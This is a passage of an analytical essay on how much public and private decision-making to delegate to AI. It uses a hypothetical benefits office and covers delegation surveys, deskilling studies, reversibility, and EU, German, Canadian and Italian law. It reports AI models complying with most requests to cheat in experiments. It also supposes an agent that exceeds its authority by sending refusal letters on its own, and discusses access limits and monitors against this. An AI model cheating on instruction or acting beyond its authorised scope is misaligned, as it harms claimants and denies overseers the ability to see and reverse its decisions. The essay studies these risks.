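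Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of wanting to delegate. People also wanted to delegate more if they expected to save money or had already used AI for the task, and less if they feared that life would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy differed a lot between areas but, after controlling for the other factors, did not predict how much people would delegate.

Participants rated how much each task affected the well-being of people they cared about, and these ratings had no detectable effect on how much they wanted to delegate. This bears directly on the objection about harm to others. The survey could have been too small to detect a weak effect, and some participants may have thought the agent would serve the people they cared about better. But if people do not delegate more cautiously when those they care about are affected, there is little reason to expect them to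 do so for strangers.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which AI carries out much of a task while a person keeps the final say. They have good evidence that people want AI to do much of the work. When participants described how they would like AI to do a task, 48% of the replies asked it to act or produce the result itself. The evidence that people want the final say is weaker, since only 8.8% of the replies explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. The other participants may have taken that right for granted, because nobody had asked them about it directly. Or they may not have thought about it, in which case they would probably accept whatever approval step an agent has.

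The participants were also judging imaginary agents, and 88% described themselves as at least moderately knowledgeable about AI. People who know less about AI, or who have just seen a real agent make a mistake, might answer differently.

### Paying to keep control

People may keep a decision even when handing it over would bring a better result. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) tested this in a laboratory game where subjects could keep a decision or leave it to another person. Most subjects valued the right to decide beyond the money it could earn them. They might value control more or less if the alternative were a machine rather than a person.

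The performance view's calculation leaves out any value that people place on control. Suppose a tenant spends time worth 40 on filling in her own application for a housing allowance, and an AI agent could do it equally well for 1, so delegating would save her 39. If she would pay more than 39 to control what goes on the form about her, she is right to do it herself, and an adviser who considered only the saving would advise her badly.

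The same reasoning does not justify leaving the decision with the official who handles the claim. She may also enjoy being in control, but her enjoyment does not benefit the claimant or make a wrongful refusal less harmful. The value people place on control matters most when they are deciding their own affairs.

### Letting a machine do the cheating

A user may choose carefully how much to delegate and still do so for a bad reason. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does the cheating for them. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. The rolls totalled 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

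The first study randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting in one of three ways. One group of delegators wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 3, report 3". Another picked a set of examples for the machine to learn from. The third set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
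|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote exact rules for the machine | about 75% |
| Chose examples for it to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a goal on a dial | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain this by the moral discomfort of cheating. Someone who writes "if the roll is 3, report 6" cannot avoid knowing that she is lying, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. The dial probably exaggerates the difference, because only one of its seven positions counted as honest. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

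A second study let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did so with each of the three methods, and those who delegated were about as honest as the people in the first study who had no choice. The way people gave instructions therefore affected what they were willing to ask for, and delegation did not merely attract those who had already decided to cheat.

In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. In the die game, they requested about as much cheating from people as from machines. In a second game, they had to declare their earnings and pay 35% of the declared amount as tax, which went to the Red Cross. They asked machines to declare slightly less than human agents, on average 82.9% of income compared with 85.0%.

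Human and AI agents differed much more in their behaviour. Human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The four AI models followed about 95% of such instructions in the die game and 60% in the tax game. Ending the user's instructions with a ban on the specific kind of false report reduced cheating by the models more than general reminders about honesty did. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer systems have since replaced, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

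Some experiments find that delegation makes people more selfish, but *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports the opposite tendency in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The incentives may explain the difference, since a player who contributes too little in that game risks losing her own money too, while someone who cheats in the die game takes money from the experimenters.

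Claiming a housing allowance is closer to the tax game. A tenant who would never understate her income herself might tell an AI agent to get her the highest possible payment and not ask how. Similarly, the office's managers might hesitate to order officials to refuse eligible tenants, but find it easier to give a system the goal of reducing payments by 10%. If the system then refuses eligible people, the managers can say they never asked for that. In both cases, the person who decides how much to delegate gains and someone else bears the loss, so the freedom to make that choice is a poor defence of the result.

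Köbis and colleagues suggest letting people choose not to delegate, or even making that the default. They also want designers to avoid controls that let users claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret its instructions. In the benefits office, managers would then have to specify which claims the system should refuse, instead of giving it a savings target.

### From private tasks to public decisions

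Most of the replies from Microsoft developers kept a required approval, yet experienced Claude Code users turned on full auto-approval in more than 40% of sessions. These results don't necessarily show that people delegate more than they say they want to. The two groups may use different tools, and one figure counts opinions about tasks while the other counts sessions. Even without those differences, the results could be consistent, because a programmer can let an agent run hundreds of commands unattended and still read the finished code before it takes effect. That would put her at the third of Choudhuri and colleagues' levels.

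The mismatch between what people want and what they do is clearer among those who keep the approval step. Claude Code users approve nearly every command they are asked about, so someone may sincerely want the final say but seldom use it to reject a command.

The die-roll experiments also suggest that people delegate more often than they say they want to. About half of the participants in the second study delegated when given the option. In the two later studies, participants tried both delegating the task and doing it themselves, and 74% then said they would rather do it themselves in future. The later studies used different participants and different ways of giving instructions, so the results don't show how many people would have acted on that preference.

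Evidence about private tasks is a poor guide to what citizens want from a public office. None of the delegation studies described here included questions about decisions that a government office makes about the participants. A person who happily lets an agent book her flights can change the booking or dismiss the agent. She can do neither as a housing claimant, and she might reasonably want more human involvement for that reason alone. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Most also wanted more control over its use in their own lives, but "control" could mean a human decision, an appeal, a vote on the rules or an off switch.

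The benefits office could find out more by letting claimants choose between the machine and an official, with the same waiting time for both, and randomly varying which option is pre-ticked on the form. Suppose 70% of claimants choose the machine when it is pre-ticked, but only 30% do when the official is. The office would then know that about 40% of claimants keep whichever option is pre-ticked, and it could not cite those claimants' choices as consent to a machine's decision.

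## Whether a delegated decision can be taken back

Under the autonomy principle, people may delegate widely because they can, in theory, override any delegation. If overrides often fail in practice, this justification for wide delegation is weaker. If a benefits office could never go back to deciding claims itself, buying the software would be a permanent choice, and the office would need better reasons for it than for a trial.

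An override can reverse one decision or withdraw the whole delegation, but withdrawing the delegation is much harder. To reverse a refusal, somebody has to notice the mistake and know the rules well enough to correct it. To withdraw the delegation, the office needs enough trained people to handle 40,000 claims a year, the money to pay them, and records they can use. An office with two good officials could correct hundreds of refusals and still be unable to handle all its claims without the machine.

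Either kind of override can fail because people have lost the skill to make the decision themselves, or because the machine is acting beyond the level of authority anyone gave it. Withdrawal can also fail because the office has reorganised its work around the machine, or because going back would put the office behind its rivals.

### Skills that fade without practice

The classic account of lost skill, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), describes industrial plant operators who mostly watch an automatic process and take over when it goes wrong. An experienced operator can bring the process smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Such skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may perform like a novice when taking over. The task is also harder than usual at that point, because a fault usually calls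 for unusual actions.

Knowledge fades too. Bainbridge argued that people readily recall only what they use often, and that they learn how a plant behaves by operating it and seeing the result. She also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on staff who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never gain those skills. In the benefits office, officials who had decided hardship claims for years before the software arrived might supervise it well, so the problem might not appear until they began to retire.

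Some measurements have since come from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that helps to detect them, but still did some examinations without it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues, who compared the examinations without AI in the three months before and after the change. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

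Other researchers doubt that AI alone caused the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also questions whether doctors with over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. Zhou adds that the patients differed between the two periods, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. In a review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) treats the finding as a signal that needs a stronger test.

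A Norwegian trial came closer to testing what happens when people take back a decision they had delegated. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies, with each doctor working first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

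| | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in the Polish doctors' performance may have been temporary, because those doctors were still using AI in their other examinations. If so, doctors who alternate between working with and without AI do worse without it, but recover once it is permanently removed.

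The Norwegian result is reassuring but imprecise. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points, close to the Polish figure of six. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The inexperienced doctors also gained experience throughout the study, which could hide a loss of skill.

Even if AI caused the whole Polish drop, patients might still be better off with it. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. If detection rises eight points when doctors use AI and falls six points when they later work without it, it improves overall as long as they use AI in more than about 43% of examinations. The two figures come from different hospitals, so this is only a rough guide. But a hospital that adopted AI and then switched it off would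 be six points below where it started, at least for a time.

### Learning with the answers at hand

Experienced staff can lose a skill, and new staff may never learn it. Anthropic tested this in a randomised trial in which 52 mostly junior programmers used a library they didn't know. Some had an AI assistant that could write the code for them. On a quiz soon afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50%, while those who had worked by hand averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a reviewer needs most. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

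Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who left all the coding to it averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the second group may have been keener to learn. Anthropic sells such assistants, which makes an unflattering result easier to believe. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, the paper on this trial, suggests that novices who rely on AI may not develop the skills they need to supervise it.

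*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments. In the first, 354 people worked on fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant for 12 problems and lost it without warning for the last three. They solved 57% of those three and skipped 20%, while people who had never had the assistant solved 74% and skipped 11%.

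Part of that gap may have come from how the researchers excluded weak participants, since people with AI could pass the screening by copying its answers. Liu and colleagues fixed this in a second experiment with 667 people, and the gap shrank. The group with AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the group without it, and the two groups no longer differed significantly in how often they skipped problems. Most of the AI users said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI.

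*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People used AI more when it cost them less, and those who asked it for help did worse once the AI was gone. A benefits official whose screen shows a recommendation before she has read the file gets the answer free, without asking.

However, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI detection performed better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally, though the study covered only six doctors. An AI that points out a growth the trainee missed may teach her what to look for, whereas one that gives her a finished answer leaves her less to practise.

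Nobody yet knows how much these short experiments reveal about whole professions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. Data on how people use AI at work mostly reflect skills they already have, and don't show whether newcomers are acquiring those skills. A benefits office's error rate could likewise fall every year while its newest officials learned little about judging hardship.

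### When the office has reorganised itself

To take a decision back from an AI system, an office needs enough staff as well as skilled staff, and this becomes harder the more labour the system saves. In a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez describes, AI support cut the work of reading scans by 44% and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. A screening programme that reduced its staff to match would then need about 79% more reading capacity to return to the old method.

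Suppose the benefits office has let most of its officials go, and recruiting and training new ones would cost 3 million. With the earlier weights on errors, the machine costs the office and claimants together 41 more per claim than officials would, or 1.64 million a year, so going back to officials would pay for itself in just under two years. If the machine were worse by only 10 a claim, that would take seven and a half years, and the office might have replaced the software by then. The office should have rejected a machine that was worse by any amount before buying it, but now that the officials are gone, it may be right to keep one that is moderately worse. Managers are best placed to withdraw the delegation but may have the least reason to, because if they looked only at their own budget they would not go back in either case.

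Record-keeping can also make it harder for the office to stop using the software. If officials used to write a paragraph on each family's hardship and the software stores only a score, new staff will have no recent examples to learn from. Individual refusals also become harder to reverse, because the files no longer contain the facts that would justify a reversal.

Organisations may start to adapt before an AI system arrives. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call this "anticipatory disinvestment". When firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to invest in learning it, and the resulting shortage of skill makes automation more necessary. For example, an office that expects new software in two years might stop training officials now.

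### When going back means falling behind

Kulveit and colleagues fit this into a larger argument about how humanity could lose control of its affairs without any AI system rebelling. They start from the claim that economies and states serve people both because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people's work. A government that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content.

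Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken both kinds of influence. Companies that insist on strict human oversight would lose business to those that hand more control to AI, and states that rely on people would fall behind rival states. As AI did more of the work, governments would draw more of their revenue from AI profits and have less reason to listen to citizens. They compare this with states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their people.

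Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed they were losing influence, they might not be able to stop it, because the systems they could use to resist would be weakening at the same time. For example, voters could ask the state to protect human jobs, but companies that had grown rich from AI would use their money to influence the state. They conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, even though each step might look sensible to whoever took it.

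Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only the feedback that makes things worse. He thinks it leaves out conflict and organised resistance, which have repeatedly redirected technologies. People also act on what they expect, as when customers who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of losing control to AI could provoke a reaction long before the loss occurred. But Jedlička also counts lock-in among the forces that shape technology, so his argument does not imply that going back would be easy.

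Recent events give Jedlička some support. Unions helped pass California's law on dismissals, and campaigners in Poland helped end the scoring of unemployed people. But both succeeded in societies that still needed people's votes and labour, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to fade. They are forecasting conditions that do not yet exist, so past resistance cannot refute them, but there is little evidence that their forecast is right.

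The benefits office faces a milder version of this pressure, because no rival office can take its claimants. To return decisions to people, its council would still have to find 1.56 million a year and explain to taxpayers why neighbouring towns manage without that expense. A legislature could remove this pressure by requiring every town to leave the same decisions to people.

### When the machine exceeds its authority

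So far, the machine has done only what the office allowed. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Such a system undermines overrides in a different way, because people can reverse a decision only if they know the machine made it. Suppose the office permits an agent to prepare refusals for an official to sign, and the agent finds a way to send the letters itself. The official, who never saw those refusals, would have no reason to look for them.

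Bainbridge described a related danger in industrial plants. An automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it, so nobody sees the trend until it is out of control. She therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". In the benefits office, this might mean a separate program that compares every letter sent with the official's signed decisions and stops the post if a letter doesn't match.

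The office can also rely less on the agent's obedience by denying it access to the payment system. An instruction not to make payments works only if the agent follows it, but without access the agent would first have to find a way around the barrier. Bainbridge thought a plant needed a reliable automatic response to any failure that would happen too fast for people to respond. If no such response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she said nobody should build the plant.

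### Delegations that people have withdrawn

People sometimes take back decisions they have delegated. Zhou's endoscopy unit at Stanford tried an AI detection system for three months. Doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with the system and 41.8% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The unit did not keep the system. Flint returned to human judgment in its search for defective water pipes, Poland stopped scoring unemployed people, and Australia withdrew Robodebt, its automated scheme for recovering welfare debts.

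These cases show that withdrawal is possible, but not that it is easy or always wise. Stanford's doctors had used the system for only three months, so they could easily go on without it. Poland gave up its scoring only after a court ruling, and Flint's search became less accurate after the withdrawal.

Unsuccessful withdrawals are also harder to find than successful ones. An office that wanted to abandon its software but could not afford to would keep using it, and perhaps nobody would record the attempt. We can therefore learn little from a list of withdrawn delegations about how often delegations can be withdrawn.

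### Keeping the ability to go back

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was impractical, having them train on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators intervene so rarely. Operators may welcome the practice. She knew of one plant where managers had to attend the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

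The benefits office could send a random 5% of claims, or 2,000 a year, to officials who decide them without seeing the machine's recommendation. At 39 extra per claim, this would cost 78,000 a year, one twentieth of what full automation saves. The sample should include ordinary claims as well as difficult ones. Bainbridge warned that automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder, and an official who sees only hardship claims may forget what an ordinary family's finances look like.

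The best direct evidence for a remedy comes from teaching. In the experiment reported in *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 people worked on fraction problems, most of them with an AI assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Between problems, some of those with the assistant received feedback on how heavily they had relied on it and what this meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved their odds of asking for complete answers and raised their odds of success on a later test without AI by about half. A second remedy awarded 10 points for a correct answer with little or no help, but only 1 point after seeing the full solution. It had no detectable effect.

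Another approach is to restrict the assistant. Maier and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which high-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT did worse in a later exam than students without AI. Students who used a version that withheld full solutions did no worse. But restrictions can demotivate weaker learners, and some people get around them. In the benefits office, the equivalent would be to hide the recommendation until the official had written down her own view.

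Tests taken without AI can show who has kept the skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI-style practice were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to elite contests. The paper attributes this to contests that prohibit AI selecting people who use it to add to their practice instead of replacing it. The benefits office could similarly require officials to pass an unaided test on unfamiliar files before supervising the machine.

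None of these studies tested expiry dates, such as a one-year limit on the machine's permission to process claims. The argument for them is that managers would have to justify keeping the machine, rather than critics having to justify removing it. But if no staff could process the claims, a refusal to renew would stop the payments, so the council would renew the permission regardless of the evidence. An expiry date is therefore of little use unless the office keeps enough people who can do the work.

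The office could find out whether it has enough staff by running without the machine for one week a year. About 770 claims arrive in a typical week, so the extra processing would cost around 30,000. If the officials could not get through them, the council would learn that it could not withdraw the delegation at short notice, and it could hire and train more staff before it needed them.

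## How law sets the level in public administration

The managers of a benefits office have less freedom than the owners of a business to decide how much to delegate to machines. A company may usually hand a decision to a machine unless a law forbids it, but a public office has only the powers the law gives it. The office therefore needs a legal basis for refusing a claim, and in some countries a separate one for letting a machine refuse it.

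Claimants can't take their claims to another office, so administrative law protects them in other ways. An office must normally let people respond before it decides against them, give its reasons, and accept that a court may review the result. In *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*, Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025) argue that the state must meet a higher standard of justification than a company using the same software, because the state has a monopoly on coercive power.

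Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, examines a hypothetical case, drawn from Dutch experience, in which a machine removes several of these protections at once. A restaurant owner, Mrs Ratatouille, applies on a government website for a bonus to cover her pandemic losses. On the last page, she reads that she doesn't qualify. The page gives no reason, and she can't correct or resubmit the form. When she contacts the office, she learns that the page was the formal refusal. She may have made a typing mistake, but there is no way to find out. Conticelli expects that she could challenge a refusal made without reasons or a hearing. But a successful challenge would establish only that the office had used the machine badly, not who should have decided whether to use one.

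### Permission from the legislature

German law clearly gives the legislature the choice of how much to delegate. Under Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment" (Lexmea's online copy of the Act, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*).

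An example in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion* (Covilla, 2024) shows the difference between discretion and the margin of assessment. A health authority that finds rotten fruit in a shop may close the shop, impose a fine or publicise the problem in the local newspaper. Choosing among these consequences is discretion. Whether soft fruit counts as rotten is a question about the condition for acting. German courts usually settle such questions themselves, but in some fields they leave the authority room to judge, which is called the margin of assessment. In the benefits office, comparing savings with the limit involves neither. Waiving the limit for hardship involves discretion, so section 35a would leave it to an official.

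Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, explain that the section was meant to let only the legislature, not the administration, choose which decisions are suitable for full automation. The legislature has chosen few. One permission, in Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, lets public broadcasters issue fee notices automatically, again only where there is no discretion. Another covers vehicle registration.

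German law places few restrictions on software that only advises officials, and such software is already common. An office without permission for full automation can therefore buy an advisory system and have an official sign every letter. If the official never disagrees with the system, claimants may not notice much difference from full automation.

The rule is also weaker than it looks, because a decision that breaks it can still stand. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that scholars would usually treat such a decision as unlawful but not void, so it remains in force until somebody challenges it, and even then a court may find that the breach made no difference. The flaw is more serious if the machine decided a matter that called for discretion, because then nobody has exercised it.

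Section 35a would not protect a German housing claimant, because social benefits have their own code. Section 31a of that code's tenth book allows full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, points out that under this rule, and a similar one for taxes, the administration decides whether to automate fully. Because the legislature has given permission in advance, the office's managers set the level of delegation.

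The managers must still consider relevant facts that a claimant reports and the automatic process would miss. For example, they could not ignore a claimant's note saying that her savings are an insurance payment after a fire. Tax law has further safeguards. Software picks out unusual returns for officials to check, officials check others at random, and taxpayers can ask for human attention in a special section of the form. The social code doesn't specify how a claimant should ask for it.

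In 2023, Finland's parliament gave authorities general permission to automate decisions by adding a chapter to the Administrative Procedure Act. An authority may decide a matter automatically if nothing in it calls for case-by-case judgment, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The system must follow rules that the authority has drawn up in advance, which in effect excludes models that learn their rules from data. The person concerned must also be able to ask a human to reconsider the decision, free of charge, unless it granted what she applied for.

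The Finnish rule divides a claim more finely than section 35a does. Under the Finnish rule, an official could judge whether a family faces hardship and enter her conclusion. The machine could then calculate the allowance and issue the decision. Under section 35a, discretion anywhere in the decision rules out full automation.

Austria has required more human involvement than either. Under its general procedure act, a person must approve each decision, according to explanatory notes published by the Austrian Parliament. Tax law had already avoided this requirement by treating automatic decisions as approved because they come from the authority's own computers. A 2026 draft law would create a legal basis for fully automatic decisions, and a later parliamentary document still lists that measure. *KI in der Verwaltung* (Kneidinger and Lohninger, 2026), a comment on the draft for the digital rights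 group epicenter.works, welcomed the idea of a legal framework in principle because Austrian offices already use AI.

### Levels that follow from impact

Canada's federal government bases the level on how much harm a decision could do. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses a system to make decisions about people or to help officials make them. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four levels.

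| Level | Likely effects of a decision | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | The machine | Nobody in particular |
| II | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | The machine | Nobody in particular |
| III | High; hard to reverse and lasting | A person | The head of the department |
| IV | Very high; irreversible | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

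From level II upward, the department must also have qualified experts review the system and publish at least a summary of what they found.

This approach can treat a visitor's permit and a deportation differently without a separate statute for each. Its weakness is that the department fills in the questionnaire about its own system. A department that takes enough precautions, such as testing its data for bias and consulting the people affected, can reduce its score by 15%. A system that scored 52% of the maximum, just inside level III, would then drop to level II, and a person would no longer have to make the final decision. The precautions may well make errors rarer, but they do not make the harm from an error, such as the loss of a home, easier to reverse.

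US federal agencies follow a looser version of the same idea. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems, assess their impact, monitor them, provide suitable human oversight and offer a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements for a particular use.

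Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, contrasts the Biden administration's emphasis on human review with the Trump administration's wish to reduce it for speed. The change in the memorandum appears smaller, since it still requires human oversight. But agencies judge how much oversight is suitable, and they have no table like Canada's that specifies when a person must decide.

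### A right for the person affected

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.

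The second exception matters most for a benefits office, and it lets the legislature choose whether a machine may decide claims. If a statute authorises automated decisions, the claimant cannot insist that an official make the first decision, so her right is strongest against an office that automates without statutory authority. The statute must still protect her interests, for instance by letting her have a person review the claim.

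Green saw a loophole in the word "solely", by which a person's click is enough to escape the rule. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed that loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells banks and landlords scores predicting whether people will pay what they owe. The bank, not SCHUFA, refuses the loan. But Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that the Court held the score itself to be an automated decision in cases where it largely determined the bank's refusal.

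If the benefits office buys a risk score from a software company and its officials follow the score almost every time, then on the Court's reasoning the score could count as the decision, even if officials sign the formal one. That reasoning fits the evidence that a reviewer's formal power may have little effect in practice. It also extends the law to a company that doesn't formally decide the claim.

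One commentator cited by Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer thinks the ruling may weaken legal protection. It replaces the question of whether a person took part, which has a clear answer, with the question of how much the machine influenced that person, which is hard to prove. Claimants seldom have the statistics to show that officials nearly always follow the score, so the commentator is right about the difficulty of proof. But the old question was easy to answer partly because it was easy to evade, and influence would be easier to prove if offices had to publish how often their officials depart from a recommendation.

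In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to list the conditions under which fully automated decisions are lawful, instead of giving people a right against them. A company could use the exception for decisions necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The exception for decisions authorised by law would remain, so the proposal would change much more for banks than for benefits offices.

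Britain has already gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which reverses the default so that organisations may generally make significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data, such as health information. A British office could therefore automate a simple claim more readily than one involving a disability, even if both depended on the same income limit.

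The British rule gives claimants a remedy after the decision, which helps only those who use it. A claimant who doesn't realise that she was refused by mistake will not ask for a person to reconsider the decision. A rule that requires legislative authorisation beforehand protects her without any action on her part, but how well it does so depends on how well the legislature has considered people in her position.

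### An official behind every decision

Italy's parliament has limited the role of AI in public decisions. Under Law 132 of September 2025, public authorities are to use AI to work faster and improve their services, but only to support the person who decides, who remains solely responsible for the decision. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, an AI system in an Italian public authority could therefore go no higher than level 5, at which it acts only with a person's approval.

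In ruling 2270 of 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, considered an algorithm that assigned teachers to schools. According to Ferrari Zumbini, the court held that authorities may use algorithms even where they have discretion, provided that the criteria are open, the people affected can take part and the system does not discriminate. *Transparency Warranties for Algorithmic Decisions in Administrative Procedures* (Iorio, 2026) adds that the machine's legal reasoning must remain identifiable, and that the case law requires a human official to adopt the final measure.

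Making a named person answerable for each decision gives the claimant somebody to question. It is less clear that this person should be *solely* responsible, since Porter traces responsibility back to the people who chose to delegate.

Ferrari Zumbini's comparison of national laws also finds that authorities are becoming responsible for how they choose, test and monitor a system as well as for each decision. In Estonia, she writes, choosing an algorithm that is too opaque or unreliable can itself breach official duty. Estonian law also obliges a person to step in when a system cannot protect values such as privacy or fairness. Unlike Italy's wording alone, these rules give managers a reason to care about the software even when an official has signed the letter.

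### Oversight as a design duty

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and places duties on the developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, but it mostly does not settle which decisions a machine may make. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, notice when something goes wrong, disregard or reverse their outputs, and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out. Public bodies must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

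Kastanas and Pavlidis stress that this oversight must be more than symbolic. But the Act leaves the level of delegation largely open. An office could require an official to approve each refusal, or let the system issue refusals while she monitors them and stops the doubtful ones. Either arrangement might satisfy Article 14. The Act would make it harder for the office to give her a system that she cannot understand or stop.

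None of these high-risk duties applies to the benefits office yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to National Law Review. In the meantime, a European benefits office must rely on the GDPR and its national law.

Gaps will remain even after 2027. Kastanas and Pavlidis point out that a system on the Act's high-risk list can be exempt from the duties if its actual use poses little risk, but a system that is not on the list does not become subject to them even when its use seriously affects people's rights.

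The Act's definition of AI leaves another gap, since a program that only applies rules written by people may not count as AI. Mrs Ratatouille's website seems to be such a program. It could refuse thousands of applicants without a hearing or a reason and not be covered by the Act, even though a model that only ranked applications for an official might be. The German and Finnish rules cover such programs because they apply to automatic decisions, whatever kind of software produces them.

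### The benefits office under three laws

The benefits office would have to work quite differently in Germany, Canada and Italy. Suppose that 36,000 of its 40,000 yearly claims depend only on the figures for income, rent and savings, and the other 4,000 involve hardship or unusual facts. The German column in the next table is based on section 31a of the social code. The Canadian column is for a town that has adopted the federal directive, which does not bind local offices. The Italian column is for a system that counts as AI.

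| | Germany | Canada | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear grant | Machine alone | Machine alone at level II, a person at level III | An official |
| Refusal because savings exceed the limit | Machine alone, unless the claimant reports facts that call for an official | Machine alone at level II, a person at level III | An official |
| Plea of hardship | Normally an official | Machine alone at level II, a person at level III | An official |
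| Who sets the level | The office, within the legislature's permission | The office, through its impact assessment | The legislature |

At 20 minutes a claim, the Italian office would need 13,300 hours of officials' time a year, and the German office only about 1,300. Law 132's general wording doesn't require the Italian office to spend that long on each claim, so Italy's stricter rule could leave hardship claims with less attention than they would get in Germany, where officials read only those claims.

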